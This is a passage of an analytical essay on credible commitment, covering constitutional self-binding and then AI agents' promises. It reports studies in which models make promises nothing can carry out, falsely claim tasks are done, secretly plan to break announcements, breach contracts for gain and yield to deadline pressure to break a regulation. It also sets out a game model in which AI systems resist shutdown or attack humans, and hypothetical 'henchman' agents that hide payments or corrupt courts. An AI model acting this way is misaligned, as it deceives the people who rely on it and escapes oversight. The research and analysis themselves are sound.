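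Posner and Vermeule also suggest independent commissions, more open decision-making, committing to act with other countries, and appointing members of the opposing party. Roosevelt put two prominent Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, in charge of the War and Navy departments. They had inside information and could have raised the alarm if his war strategy had strayed too far from the public interest. To persuade a war-weary public that the Soviet Union was a threat, Harry Truman won over Arthur Vandenberg, a powerful Republican senator and former isolationist. In return, Truman had to consult Republicans and let them influence his policy.

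This loss of control is the main drawback of such methods, and a president has to decide whether the extra trust justifies it. A president who needs to act quickly or in secret may decide that it doesn't.

### Whether a people can tie itself to the mast

Many writers have described constitutions as a nation's way of binding itself. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes an early version from the philosopher Spinoza, who compared a kingdom's fundamental laws to the orders Ulysses gave his crew. In his view, a king's ministers obey him by refusing any later command that breaks those laws. Rothwell's *Ulysses Rebound* (2025) quotes the American senator John Potter Stockton, who in 1871 called constitutions "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments".

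In 1979 Elster wrote that regular elections could be seen as a way for voters to protect themselves against their own impulsiveness. In 2000 he called this a mistake and wrote, "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind." He gave two reasons to doubt that constitutions are a form of self-binding: they may bind other people instead of their makers, and they may not be able to bind at all.

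Ulysses asked his crew to tie up only him, but most constitutions that last bind people who never agreed to them. The Americans who ratified theirs in the 1780s were all dead within a lifetime, and most of the people living under it at the time had no vote on it. Even when a constitution is new, a majority may use it to restrict a minority, or a party that expects to lose power may use it to restrict its successors.

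The second reason is that a society has nobody outside it to enforce its commitments. A saver can leave her money with a bank that won't return it early, but a nation's judges, soldiers and officials all belong to the nation. If enough of them agree to ignore the constitution, nobody else will enforce it. The difficulty of getting so many people to agree is itself a restraint, so constitutions do seem to have some binding force, but the gold clauses show how quickly that restraint can disappear.

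Jeremy Waldron's *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998) raises a deeper objection, which would apply even if everyone had voted for the constitution. The drinker who gives away his car keys knows what he ought to do and fears that he won't do it, whereas citizens who argue about free speech or abortion disagree about what they ought to do, and keep disagreeing after the constitution is in force. A later majority that reads a right differently has, with unimpaired judgment, reached another view of a hard question, possibly the one the losing side held at the start.

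Waldron gives the example of Bridget, who is torn between two views of religion. One day she settles on one, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key, asking the friend not to return it if she has doubts. When the doubts come and she asks for the key, the friend can't refuse simply out of respect for Bridget's wishes, because both views are hers and refusing means taking sides between them. For Waldron, a court that strikes down a law in the name of the people's earlier commitment is often taking sides in the same way. The judges also have to decide what the commitment means, whereas the rope that held Ulysses needed no interpretation.

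The political theorist Stephen Holmes had answered part of this objection in 1988, in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*. He argued that many constitutional rules create powers that nobody would otherwise have, so they are not only restraints. Grammar restricts what a speaker may say, but without it he could hardly say anything. Similarly, a crowd cannot pass a law until some rule settles who may vote, how they vote and what counts as a decision. Later generations did not write the rules they inherit, but they are freer than they would be with no constitution, because they can spend their time on policy instead of arguing about procedure.

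Holmes's reply works well for rules of this kind. It also fits England after 1688, where a king who was less free to break his promises could raise far more money for his wars. It is weaker as a defense of rights that a majority can't override. A legislature could function well without a fixed rule on abortion, so anyone who wants judges to enforce one needs a better argument than that legislatures need procedures. A rule that creates a power must also give it to somebody, and those who don't get it may reasonably ask why.

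Rothwell argues that both supporters and critics of the Ulysses comparison wrongly assume that people can be committed only by their own choice. In her view, whether someone is committed is often outside their control.

The argument from credibility doesn't require a ruler to bind himself. A lender cares whether the king can default and what will happen to him if he does, not whether he chose the limits on his power. North and Weingast write that those limits were "forced, often violently, upon the Crown", yet people lent to it as never before.

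The argument from self-command works only if the people who impose a constraint are the same people it binds. Ulysses' crew may ignore his shouts because he told them to beforehand. If they had tied him up on their own initiative, they would need some other justification, such as knowing better than he did what was good for him. An earlier generation that binds a later one also needs another justification, and calling both generations "the people" does not provide it.

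A government can make a credible promise without the consent of the people who pay for it. Lenders had come to trust the government more, but Parliament paid the interest on the new debt largely from excise and customs duties. These raised prices for everyone, including the great majority of people, who could not vote and so had little say in whether to make the promise.

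## What can hold an AI agent to a commitment, and how well it holds

After 1688, people lent to the English government because others who would lose from a default could prevent one. Someone who accepts a promise from an AI agent needs a comparable reason to rely on it. The agent usually has no money for a court to take, and its user can shut it down and quickly start a new copy. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) argues that others can therefore treat its promises only as "cheap talk", the economists' term for statements that bind nobody and that the speaker loses nothing by making.

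Several things might still make an agent keep a commitment. Its developer may have trained it to keep promises, or a penalty may deter it from breaking them. Other people may be able to inspect the agent and predict what it will do. The developer may also be unable or unwilling to change it later. Most experiments so far concern training.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

Most AI agents run on a language model, a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to continue a passage. Developers then train it further, rewarding some responses and discouraging others, until it tends to behave as they want. Nothing outside the agent enforces this tendency, so it is the closest thing an AI agent has to resolute choice.

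An agent can't keep a promise that it has no means of keeping. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to remind her tomorrow to pay the rent, and it agrees. If it runs only when she writes to it and has no scheduling tool, nothing will happen tomorrow. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave 293 requests of this kind to four fairly small models that anyone can download. When the models had no tools, 37.2% of their replies contained a promise that nothing could carry out, and another 8.7% falsely reported that the job was done. A stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of its replies, although it was also the judge of all the replies, including its own. (Human checkers found the judge rather strict. Even if it was wrong in every disputed case, the small models failed at least 31.5% of the time.)

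The models failed partly because they hadn't been told that they ran only when the user sent a message. Telling them this cut the failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0%. Giving them a scheduler instead cut the rate to 14.8%, but they still didn't use the scheduler for about 8% of the promises that needed it.

Anyone who knows an agent's tools can easily spot an empty promise as soon as the agent makes it. When Tang and colleagues had a program check each reply and had the model rewrite the faulty ones, the failure rate without tools fell to about 3%.

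### Promises that an agent could keep

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told each of nine models that it had publicly announced a move in a game, then let it choose its real move in private. On average, the models departed from the announcement 56.6% of the time. The rate was 29.4% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 68.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

This is less bad than it sounds because the researchers chose the announcements themselves and told the models to maximize their own payout. Many of the broken promises also hurt nobody. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, compared with 38.4% when their gain came at the group's expense.

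In a later experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models write their own announcements. Five copies of the same model played ten rounds of a game. In each round, every copy wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, saw the others' announcements and then moved. In one game, five diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish gives 5 units of enjoyment and costs 2, while an expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. Each diner nets 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But a single diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 5 units of enjoyment and pays only 1.2 more, because the others share the cost.

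OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke its announcement 96.7% of the time in this game, but only 15.3% of the time in a game where the group's reward depends on the member who makes the least effort. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 61.9% across six games. A good record in one game was therefore a poor guide to how a model would behave in another. Models could also become more or less reliable with experience. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the diners' game but only 6% in the second, while GPT-5.2 became less reliable over time in a game about who should volunteer for a costly task.

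In the games with the most broken announcements, the agents had already written over 90% of the breaches into their private plans. This is a different fault from time inconsistency, because in these cases the agents never planned to do what they announced. (A written plan is itself only text from the model, and may not reflect how it arrived at its move.)

Agents can break their announcements without anyone losing. Copies of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick kept announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which left all of them better off than the GPT-5.2 diners. They were predictable but not credible, since anyone who learned to expect the opposite of what they announced could have forecast their orders very well. Mixed groups did worse. Some models treated announcements as binding and others didn't, and the resulting gap in payoffs lasted all ten rounds.

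*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a setting closer to ordinary business, with catering contracts in which the customer pays and the supplier delivers in alternating weeks. The other party was a program that kept the contract for as long as the agent did. Depending on the model and its role, the agents broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, and making a contract easier to keep hardly changed these rates. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment once all the food had arrived and it had no future trust to lose. This raised its average payoff to 366, compared with 344 for a customer that kept its contracts.

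When the researchers told the agents not to cheat a cooperative partner, or told them they would deal with the same partner again, breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. But the partner can't see what instructions an agent has received, and a principal who wants more profit has a reason to leave these out.

In the games and catering contracts, the researchers asked the agents for high payoffs and by default gave no instruction about honesty, so the results may exaggerate how often agents break promises in everyday use. They are still the right results for judging credibility, which depends on what an agent does when it would gain by breaking its word. Even then, the record is mixed. *From Apology to Action* (2026) reports exchanges in which GPT-5.5 wrote that it wanted to rebuild trust and then cooperated, while Claude proposed that both sides cooperate and then took advantage of a partner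 who did.

An agent that keeps promises also has to know when a promise is over and who can end it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) finds that language models often get this wrong in simulated workplace chats. Smaller models keep a promise even after the person they made it to has released them, while larger ones drop it when anyone tells them to. If a bystander then says the promise still stands, nearly all of them obey. A clear rule about who may release a promise helps, and so does a record of whether the promise still stands, which the agent can keep itself.

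### Rules under pressure at work

An agent may also have to keep rules it never promised to keep. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models each act as a purchasing assistant in a company's internal chat, where an employee asked which supplier to use for printer toner. A state environmental regulation favored certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and took a week to deliver, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and took two days.

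When the researchers wrote in the agent's instructions that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, ten of the twelve models chose one every time. When they wrote only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, three models trained mainly as general assistants complied at least 96% of the time. The other nine, which the researchers classed as trained mainly to complete tasks, had compliance rates from 19% to 93%. This suggests that training can make a disposition firmer, although the models differ in many other ways and the researchers don't claim to have isolated the cause.

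Pleading an urgent deadline was the most effective way to get the models to break the rule. With the milder wording and a small, unlikely fine, every model complied 9% of the time or less when an employee did this. When the models were also instructed to follow all applicable laws whatever the user asked, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash went back to 100% compliance, but none of the others got above 45%.

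The milder wording may have led some models to treat certification as optional, and most of the twelve were models that companies can download and adapt rather than the most capable ones. I expect both made the figures worse than they would be for a strong model with a plainly worded rule. But the added instruction made clear that the law came first, and most of the models still gave in to the deadline. Offices have deadlines all the time, so this weakness would come up in ordinary work.

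In 94.5% of 6,743 violations, the agent mentioned the regulation in its reply, so a person who reads the replies could catch many violations before the company places the order. Asking an agent to double-check its choice often turned a violation into a compliant answer and rarely did the reverse.

### Fines, and agents with nothing to lose

A court makes a builder keep his contract by making a breach expensive. An AI agent that owns nothing can't pay damages, so for now a fine can influence it only by taking money from its principal.

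Okamoto and colleagues tested this by telling the agents what fine the company would face. The small fine was $2,400, exactly what the company would save by using the cheapest uncertified supplier, and an audit was unlikely. If the chance of an audit were one in ten, the fine would cost the company $240 on average. Mentioning the small fine made several models less likely to obey. Google's Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the regulation "requires" certification and no fine was mentioned. Its compliance fell to 34% when it was told about the small fine, and returned to 100% when the fine was $7,200 and likely. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported a similar effect in 2000. When day-care centers introduced a fine for lateness, more parents came late, apparently because they took the fine as a price.

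An agent might keep a commitment if it has something to lose by breaking it. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others, but all do better if all cooperate. They told each model to maximize its own points and compared several ways of encouraging cooperation. In the table, 0% means everyone exploits everyone else and 100% means everyone cooperates.

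| Arrangement | Gains from cooperation achieved |
|---|---|
| A single round, with nothing added | 7% |
| New partners each round, whose recent record is visible | 32% |
| The same, with the records of the partners' partners too | 23% |
| The same partner for many rounds | 59% |
| A mediator that moves for those who delegate to it | 70% |
| A contract that moves points between players | 80% |

In theory, each of the added arrangements could sustain full cooperation. In practice, penalties and delegation worked much better than a visible record, which private-sector economists had ranked among the best ways for a central bank to earn credibility. The models seem to have used records badly, since giving them more history made the results worse. The contract also had an advantage over real contracts because the game moved the points automatically, so nobody had to find the agent, sue it and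 collect.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems property of their own. They are concerned with future systems that are roughly as capable as people and have goals that conflict with ours. Under present law, such a system would be its developer's property. The developer would want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system would want to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone, and they count switching an AI off for good as an attack.

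| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't change this, because it already expects humans to destroy it if they can.

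A law against deleting AI systems might help a little. Suppose it raised the payoff to an AI that submits from 0 to 1,500 and lowered the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI would then rather submit than fight, but this depends heavily on the figures. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it from fighting. They would not stick to that arrangement, because it would leave them with less than 2,999 and they could get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone. The promise of protection is also time-inconsistent. Any protection lowers the humans' payoff, so the AI has reason to expect that they will withdraw it later.

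Salib and Goldstein would instead make trade possible by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. In their example, a buyer and a seller gain 3 each if both keep their bargain. Without a court, one who cheats an honest partner gets 5, so neither would keep it. A court cuts the cheater's payoff to 2, and both then keep the bargain. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since no court would survive the attack to enforce it, but a court could enforce a smaller contract, such as one to supply a vaccine in return for computing time.

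Small trades matter because the two sides can repeat them. At 3 per trade, it takes 1,667 trades to outweigh the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. The sides also have to expect the trading to last. If there is a 0.1% chance after each trade that the relationship will end for some other reason, the expected total from trade is 3/0.001 = 3,000, and attacking is still better. At 0.05%, the total is 6,000, and peace is better.

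Even then, each side must trust the other enough to choose peace. Suppose lasting peace is worth 6,000 to each side, with the other payoffs as before. If q is the chance that the other side will be peaceful, peace is worth 6,000q and attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q), so peace is the better choice only if q is above one half. If peace is worth 20,000, a chance of just over 6% is enough. Salib and Goldstein accept that mutual attack remains a stable outcome, but think that granting the rights would itself signal that humans mean to cooperate.

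One objection is that an AI could spend its money on weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that what matters is whether it would gain more by fighting than by trading. In one of their examples, a war destroys a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can therefore expect 40% from fighting, and both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each side more than that. This reasoning holds while the sides are evenly matched. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 95%, it could expect 76% from a war, and humans who saw this coming would have a reason to attack early. Partly for this reason, Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to have complete privacy. They would also let the law stop recognizing an AI's property if it used that property to become more dangerous. They concede that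 contract rights will do little good if people eventually have nothing worth selling to AIs.

Taking property as a penalty raises two further difficulties with the agents people use today. A court that takes one copy's money may leave other copies with the same aims untouched. Losing property also deters only an agent that wants property for something, and an agent that books holidays for its principal may have no projects of its own to pay for. In that case, the principal could put down a deposit that the other party keeps if the agent breaks its word. This would back the commitment without giving the agent any new rights. The smokers who put up their own money had a contract of this kind.

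### Reading the other agent

Penalties apply after a breach, and people might not need them if they could see beforehand what an agent would do. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described an extreme version of this situation, which he called *program equilibrium*.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. They play once, so neither has a reputation to protect, and each does better by defecting.

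Now suppose that each player must submit a computer program to move on their behalf, and each program can read the other before it moves. One player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If the second player submits the same text, both players get 2. If the second player submits anything else, the first program defects and the second player gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so two selfish players can cooperate in a single round without a court.

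An extra space in one of the programs would ruin this. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a sturdier program. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, they simulate each other in a chain that has a 5% chance of ending at each step, so it lasts about 20 steps on average, and both programs then cooperate. A program that always defects against this one would get 3 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, or 1.1 on average, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

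Language models can write and read such programs. In experiments reported in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), some of the programs that emerged were cooperative and others were deceptive. Reading an opponent's code therefore helps only a reader who can tell when it is deceptive. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that the method can also fail if the reader can't see all of the code or if someone changes it after the inspection.

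A neural network is much harder to read than a program. A programmer who wants an agent to pay its bills writes a line of code that makes it pay, and another programmer can find that line. A network's behavior comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and no single number represents paying bills. Even someone with a perfect copy of the network couldn't tell from looking at the numbers whether the agent will pay.

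She could run the copy and watch, but that would show only what the network does with the instructions she gives it. One added sentence about a fine lowered Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%, so she would need the principal's exact instructions, which the principal has every reason to keep private. The test for identical text still works, since two agents can confirm that they run the same network with the same instructions. But that isn't enough by itself, because the five GPT-5.2 diners were all copies of one model and still ended up ordering the expensive dish.

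Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this is easier to read than the numbers. It reveals a lot, as the private plans in the diners' game did, but not everything. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues found that most of the models, when they broke a promise, usually showed no sign in their reasoning that they had noticed. Three of the twelve purchasing assistants did not mention the regulation in 11% to 15% of their violations.

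Most people who deal with an agent won't inspect it themselves and will have to rely on someone who has. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI agents should have identifiers that link them to a responsible person or company, along with certificates of how they behave. An identifier would help with penalties, because a court would know whom to pursue. A certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it. If an agent keeps its word in 100 tests out of 100, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, since an agent that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing them all. The test results apply only to situations like those tested, and the certificate should lapse when anyone changes the model or its standing instructions.

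### Whoever can retrain the agent can untie it

The developer can usually train the model further, give it new standing instructions or withdraw it at any time. McCallum objected that contracts for central bankers only move the temptation to someone else, and the same objection applies here. Even if a developer has firmly trained its agent to keep promises, other people also have to trust the developer not to train it differently.

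Andrew Hall, a political economist, makes this argument about Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), he praises its content but points out that Anthropic "writes it, interprets it, enforces it, and can rewrite it tomorrow". He compares the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, who believed in religious tolerance and a free press but left no institution that could make his successors share those beliefs. Anthropic instructs Claude not to help even Anthropic gain power illegitimately, but it could also retrain Claude to approve of whatever the company does.

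Hall wants developers to accept outside limits, much as North and Weingast thought the English Crown had to. He suggests that Anthropic start by creating an outside board of five to seven people who could see its safety tests and delay any release by 90 days. The enforcer could be a government, a trust or an insurer, as long as the company can't dismiss it. A developer that fears losing ground could promise to accept such limits once its rivals do.

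Developers' published safety commitments give some idea of how well a commitment holds without an outside enforcer. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. That April OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, arguing that stopping would do little good while others went ahead.

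The companies may have made these changes in good faith. OpenAI's change works like an escape clause, and announcing one beforehand is better than inventing one in an emergency. Anthropic may well be right that pausing while others continued would achieve little. But rivals were always likely to press ahead, and a promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing. Nobody outside these companies had to agree to the revisions, so outsiders should treat such commitments as statements of current policy.

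Developers should still keep the power to retrain their agents, because a model that drops its promises because of something a bystander says needs correcting. Retraining causes a problem only when it changes an agent that other people have already relied on. A developer could give up the power to surprise them by agreeing that changes to how its agents treat promises will apply only to new agreements, or only after a notice period longer than most agreements last. A legislature that can change a central bank's mandate only slowly gives up a similar power. The developer could then repair faults without cheating anyone who had already relied on the agent. Because a developer has assets, a court could enforce that contract in the ordinary way.

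If a developer trains an agent to keep promises, the agent has not bound itself in Elster's sense, because it did not choose the constraint, much as a child does not choose a strict upbringing. The agents in Tewolde and colleagues' games came closer to binding themselves, since they proposed and voted on the contracts that then governed them.

It makes little difference to the other party who bound the agent, just as it made little difference to the English king's lenders who bound him. A supplier waiting for an agent's payment should ask who could change the agent before the payment is due and what they would lose by doing so. The answer may be the developer or a principal who can simply give the agent new instructions.

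An agent that can bind itself, for instance by putting up a deposit, can fit a commitment to a particular deal and partner, whereas training alone gives it only the general reliability its developer chose. It could also use this ability to make threats, so a developer might reasonably let its agents put up deposits but not bind themselves however they like.

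## Whether a commitment to law makes an AI agent credible

Even if nobody retrains a buyer's agent before payment is due, the supplier still has to judge whether the agent will pay. One suggestion is to deal only with agents known to obey the law, even when their principals would gain by breaking it. The argument that this makes an agent credible has three steps:

1. Other people often have to act before the agent does, for instance by spending money or handing over goods.
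2. Before they act, they forecast what the agent will do afterward. If it is free to choose whatever then serves its principal best, they may foresee that it will cheat them, and refuse to deal.
3. If they know that the agent is committed to obeying the law, they expect it to give them what it legally owes, so they can go ahead.

Kydland and Prescott's case against discretion in economic policy starts the same way. The claim to defend here is that a commitment to law in particular would change people's forecasts enough to matter.

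### A part that only one buyer wants

Suppose a supplier can make a machine part that fits only one buyer's equipment. (The figures here are invented for illustration.) The supplier must spend 40 on the part before delivery, and the buyer has promised to pay 60. Once the part exists, nobody else wants it, so the buyer's AI agent can refuse to pay more than 10. The supplier can sue, but courts will make good the missing 50 with a probability of only 0.2. It therefore expects

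10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20,

which is less than the 40 it would spend, so it declines the order.

This can happen even if the agent isn't malicious. After delivery, withholding the money cuts the buyer's expected payment from 60 to 20, so an agent that cares only about the buyer will withhold it. A seller who foresees this won't make the deal. If the part is worth 100 to the buyer, an honest deal would have left the buyer 40 better off, so the buyer would do better with an agent that it couldn't use to cheat.

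Now let p be the probability, in the supplier's view, that the agent is law-following and will pay the 60 it owes. The supplier expects

60p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 40p,

which reaches 40 when p is 0.5. So it will make the part if it thinks the agent at least as likely to be law-following as not.

The confidence it needs depends on how well the courts work:

| Chance that courts make good the loss | What the supplier expects from an agent that cheats | Lowest p at which it makes the part |
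|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 0 |

A law-following agent is therefore most useful where legal enforcement is weak. Even there, the law determines what the buyer owes, and the agent pays without waiting for a court to make it.

Enforcement may well be weak where AI agents are involved. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who staffs a company with unsupervised AI agents. It may be hard to hold the founder liable for their actions, and nobody can sue the agents because they aren't legal persons. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which proposed law-following agents, also notes that lawbreaking by a capable agent may be hard to detect, that its victims may struggle to prove what caused their loss, and that a company may own too little to pay them.

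In one example, an AI agent running a state prison punishes a prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, and he loses his eyesight. He has no chance of compensation, though he could have sued a human warden. He can't sue software, the medical staff were deceived, and in this state the government is immune from such lawsuits.

The supplier's belief matters as much as the agent's behavior. If three in ten buyers have law-following agents and the supplier can't tell which, it expects 20 + 40 × 0.3 = 32 from each buyer and turns them all away, including those that would have paid. A test that every law-following agent passes would solve this if at least four in seven of the other agents failed it.

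### A truce between two AI firms

O'Keefe and his coauthors write mainly about crime and the abuse of government power, not promises. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its principal and has no commitment to law. It obeys the law mainly to keep its principal out of trouble, so it will break the law when its principal is unlikely to suffer for it. If the state could rely on agents to follow the law, it could spend less on policing them and would have less reason to pry into their owners' affairs. A footnote extends this reasoning to the cost of enforcing private contracts and treaties.

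Cullen O'Keefe had argued for that extension in 2022, using the example of two leading AI firms that want to stop racing each other. They could agree to meet common safety standards and share the profits from the advanced AI that each hopes to build. But each firm will act through its AI agents, and the first firm may worry about how the second firm's agent will enrich that firm's shareholders. The agent could set up another agent that secretly earns money and mails checks straight to the shareholders. The money would never pass through the second firm, so the first would find it hard to claim a share even if it found out. The agent might also corrupt the courts that would hear the dispute. Since the firms can foresee all this, they probably won't make the deal.

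O'Keefe's remedy is for both firms to promise that all their advanced agents will be law-following, and to let a neutral inspector check. They would instruct the agents to treat the agreement as binding on them, since the law might not do so by itself. In a dispute, neither firm could use an AI system that the other lacked, and any unclear term would have the meaning that restricts the agents more. O'Keefe thought that the result would probably not be watertight, but that it would reassure both sides much more than a deal without law-following agents. (The firms would also have to check that antitrust law allows their deal, because a law-following agent should refuse to carry out an illegal one.)

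The example shows an advantage of law over a longer contract. The firms' lawyers could ban secret checks to shareholders if they thought of them, but a capable agent would look for something they hadn't thought of. Laws against fraud and bribery already cover many such tricks without listing them. But the example depends heavily on the inspector, because the firms still have their original problem if nobody can tell whether an agent is law-following.

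O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest ways to make law-following profitable. A government could use agents that refuse to deal with any other agent unless it is verifiably law-following, for example through a digital identifier that certifies its test results. If suppliers did the same, the buyer in the example would lose 40 on every part it couldn't order, giving it a good reason to get a law-following agent. They also propose that people should be able to cancel bad contracts that an AI henchman talked them into.

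Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) make the credibility argument more briefly in their survey of the field, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They write that law helps people who know little about each other to cooperate, and that it may help designers build more predictable AI systems. They also cite Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems contract rights.

None of this work tests whether people would trust a law-following agent more than another agent. There is better evidence that trust in AI agents is low. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that banks have begun to block outside AI agents from their customers' accounts, and warns that trading partners, insurers and lenders may refuse to deal with a company until it can answer legal questions about its agents. It also cites a 2025 survey by the consulting firm Capgemini, which found that the share of large organizations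 that trusted fully autonomous agents had fallen from 43% to 27% in a year. This evidence supports the claim that people will refuse to deal with agents they can't rely on, but it doesn't show that a commitment to law would restore their trust.

### Anthropic's case for judgment

Anthropic mostly prefers judgment to rules for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) grants that clear rules have benefits. People know in advance what the model should do, can spot violations more easily, and don't have to trust the model's good sense. Rules also make it harder to manipulate the model into behaving badly. But rules often miss situations their writers didn't foresee, and following them rigidly can then defeat their purpose.

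Askell and colleagues favor judgment for two reasons. They think Claude is capable enough to be trusted the way people trust experienced professionals. They also think that training a model on a narrow, unexplained rule can change its behavior well beyond that rule. For example, if Claude learned to always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, even when this doesn't help the person, it might come to put protecting itself above meeting people's needs. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) agrees that a model trained for judgment should, in principle, cope better as circumstances change.

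Anthropic keeps a short list of things that Claude should never do. Askell and colleagues think firm rules make the most sense when mistakes would be so severe that people must be able to predict and check what the model does, when the model's judgment may not be robust enough, and when people would have a reason to manipulate the model if it had no firm commitment.

The supplier fears that, after delivery, the buyer's agent will correctly judge what is best for the buyer. This problem differs somewhat from those above because it doesn't require the agent to make a mistake or be manipulated. Anthropic could answer that Claude is meant to care about everyone its actions affect, including the supplier, and not only the buyer.

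Good values don't fully remove the problem. Suppose the buyer is a hospital short of money and the supplier is a rich company. Once the part has arrived, the 50 would do more good for patients than for the company's owners, and an agent that weighs everyone's interests fairly may well decide to keep it. The supplier foresees this and never makes the part, so the patients are worse off than if the agent had been unable to keep the money. Barro's benevolent policymaker needs binding promises for the same reason.

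A wise enough agent might work this out and, by its own judgment, adopt a binding rule to pay its debts. If the supplier knew about the rule, it would have no reason to worry about being paid. But an agent that still decides case by case whether to pay could offer the same assurances before delivery.

Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's two lead authors, said in a talk given in a personal capacity that an ideal constitution would let people predict to a significant degree how the model will behave in a given situation, though there may be limits to this (Carlsmith 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). Publishing the constitution also lets people distinguish behavior the company intended from behavior it didn't. But Carlsmith thinks the document may work better as a guide to raising the model than as a law for the model to follow.

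Some critics want firmer rules. In *The Code Is Not the Law*, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue that the more a model relies on broad virtues instead of definite rules, the more power passes to the company that defines the virtues and decides on exceptions. Definite rules also make breaches obvious. If an agent should pay a contract price of 60 and pays 10, anybody can see that it has broken the rule, but if it should use good judgment, its developer can always explain why this case was different. Reputation can therefore enforce a standard that is easy to check, even without a court.

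Anthropic's worry about side effects also applies to law, because training an agent to obey every regulation without explanation might teach it to care mostly about avoiding blame. Developers could reduce this risk as Anthropic recommends, by explaining why keeping the law matters to the people who rely on it.

### When the law is unclear

An agent committed to law still has to work out what the law requires, so the commitment leaves in place some of the judgment it was supposed to remove. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that every attempt to guide future behavior by rules or principles is vague to some degree. It also describes an experiment in which a model trained on a single principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, behaved quite well. This suggests that a vague instruction can produce good behavior on average, but a supplier needs to know how the agent will handle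 its particular invoice.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent that follows its own reading of the law may reach wildly unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would decide and act accordingly, which ties its reading to an existing human authority.

How the agent reads unclear contracts can make a large difference. Suppose the supplier is certain that the buyer's agent follows the law, but thinks the contract may turn out to be unclear about the price. If the agent reads every unclear contract in the buyer's favor, the supplier gets 60 when the contract is clear and expects 20, as before, when it isn't. It will make the part only if the chance of an unclear contract is at most 50%. If the agent instead does what it thinks a court would decide, and courts would side with the supplier in half the unclear cases, the supplier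 expects 35 in those cases, halfway between 60 and 10. It will then make the part if the chance of an unclear contract is at most 80%.

However, the agent should predict only how a court would rule if the court heard the whole case. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that it shouldn't count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon, even if these would change the outcome. The supplier's example suggests that it also shouldn't count on nobody suing. An agent is still an AI henchman if it knows the law well but treats the buyer's debt as 20 because courts are slow and expensive.

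Predicting how courts would rule gives no guidance on questions that courts never hear. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the many legal rules that bind the US executive branch but are unlikely ever to come before a judge. This matters less for commercial promises, since somebody can usually sue over an unpaid bill, even if suing isn't worth the trouble.

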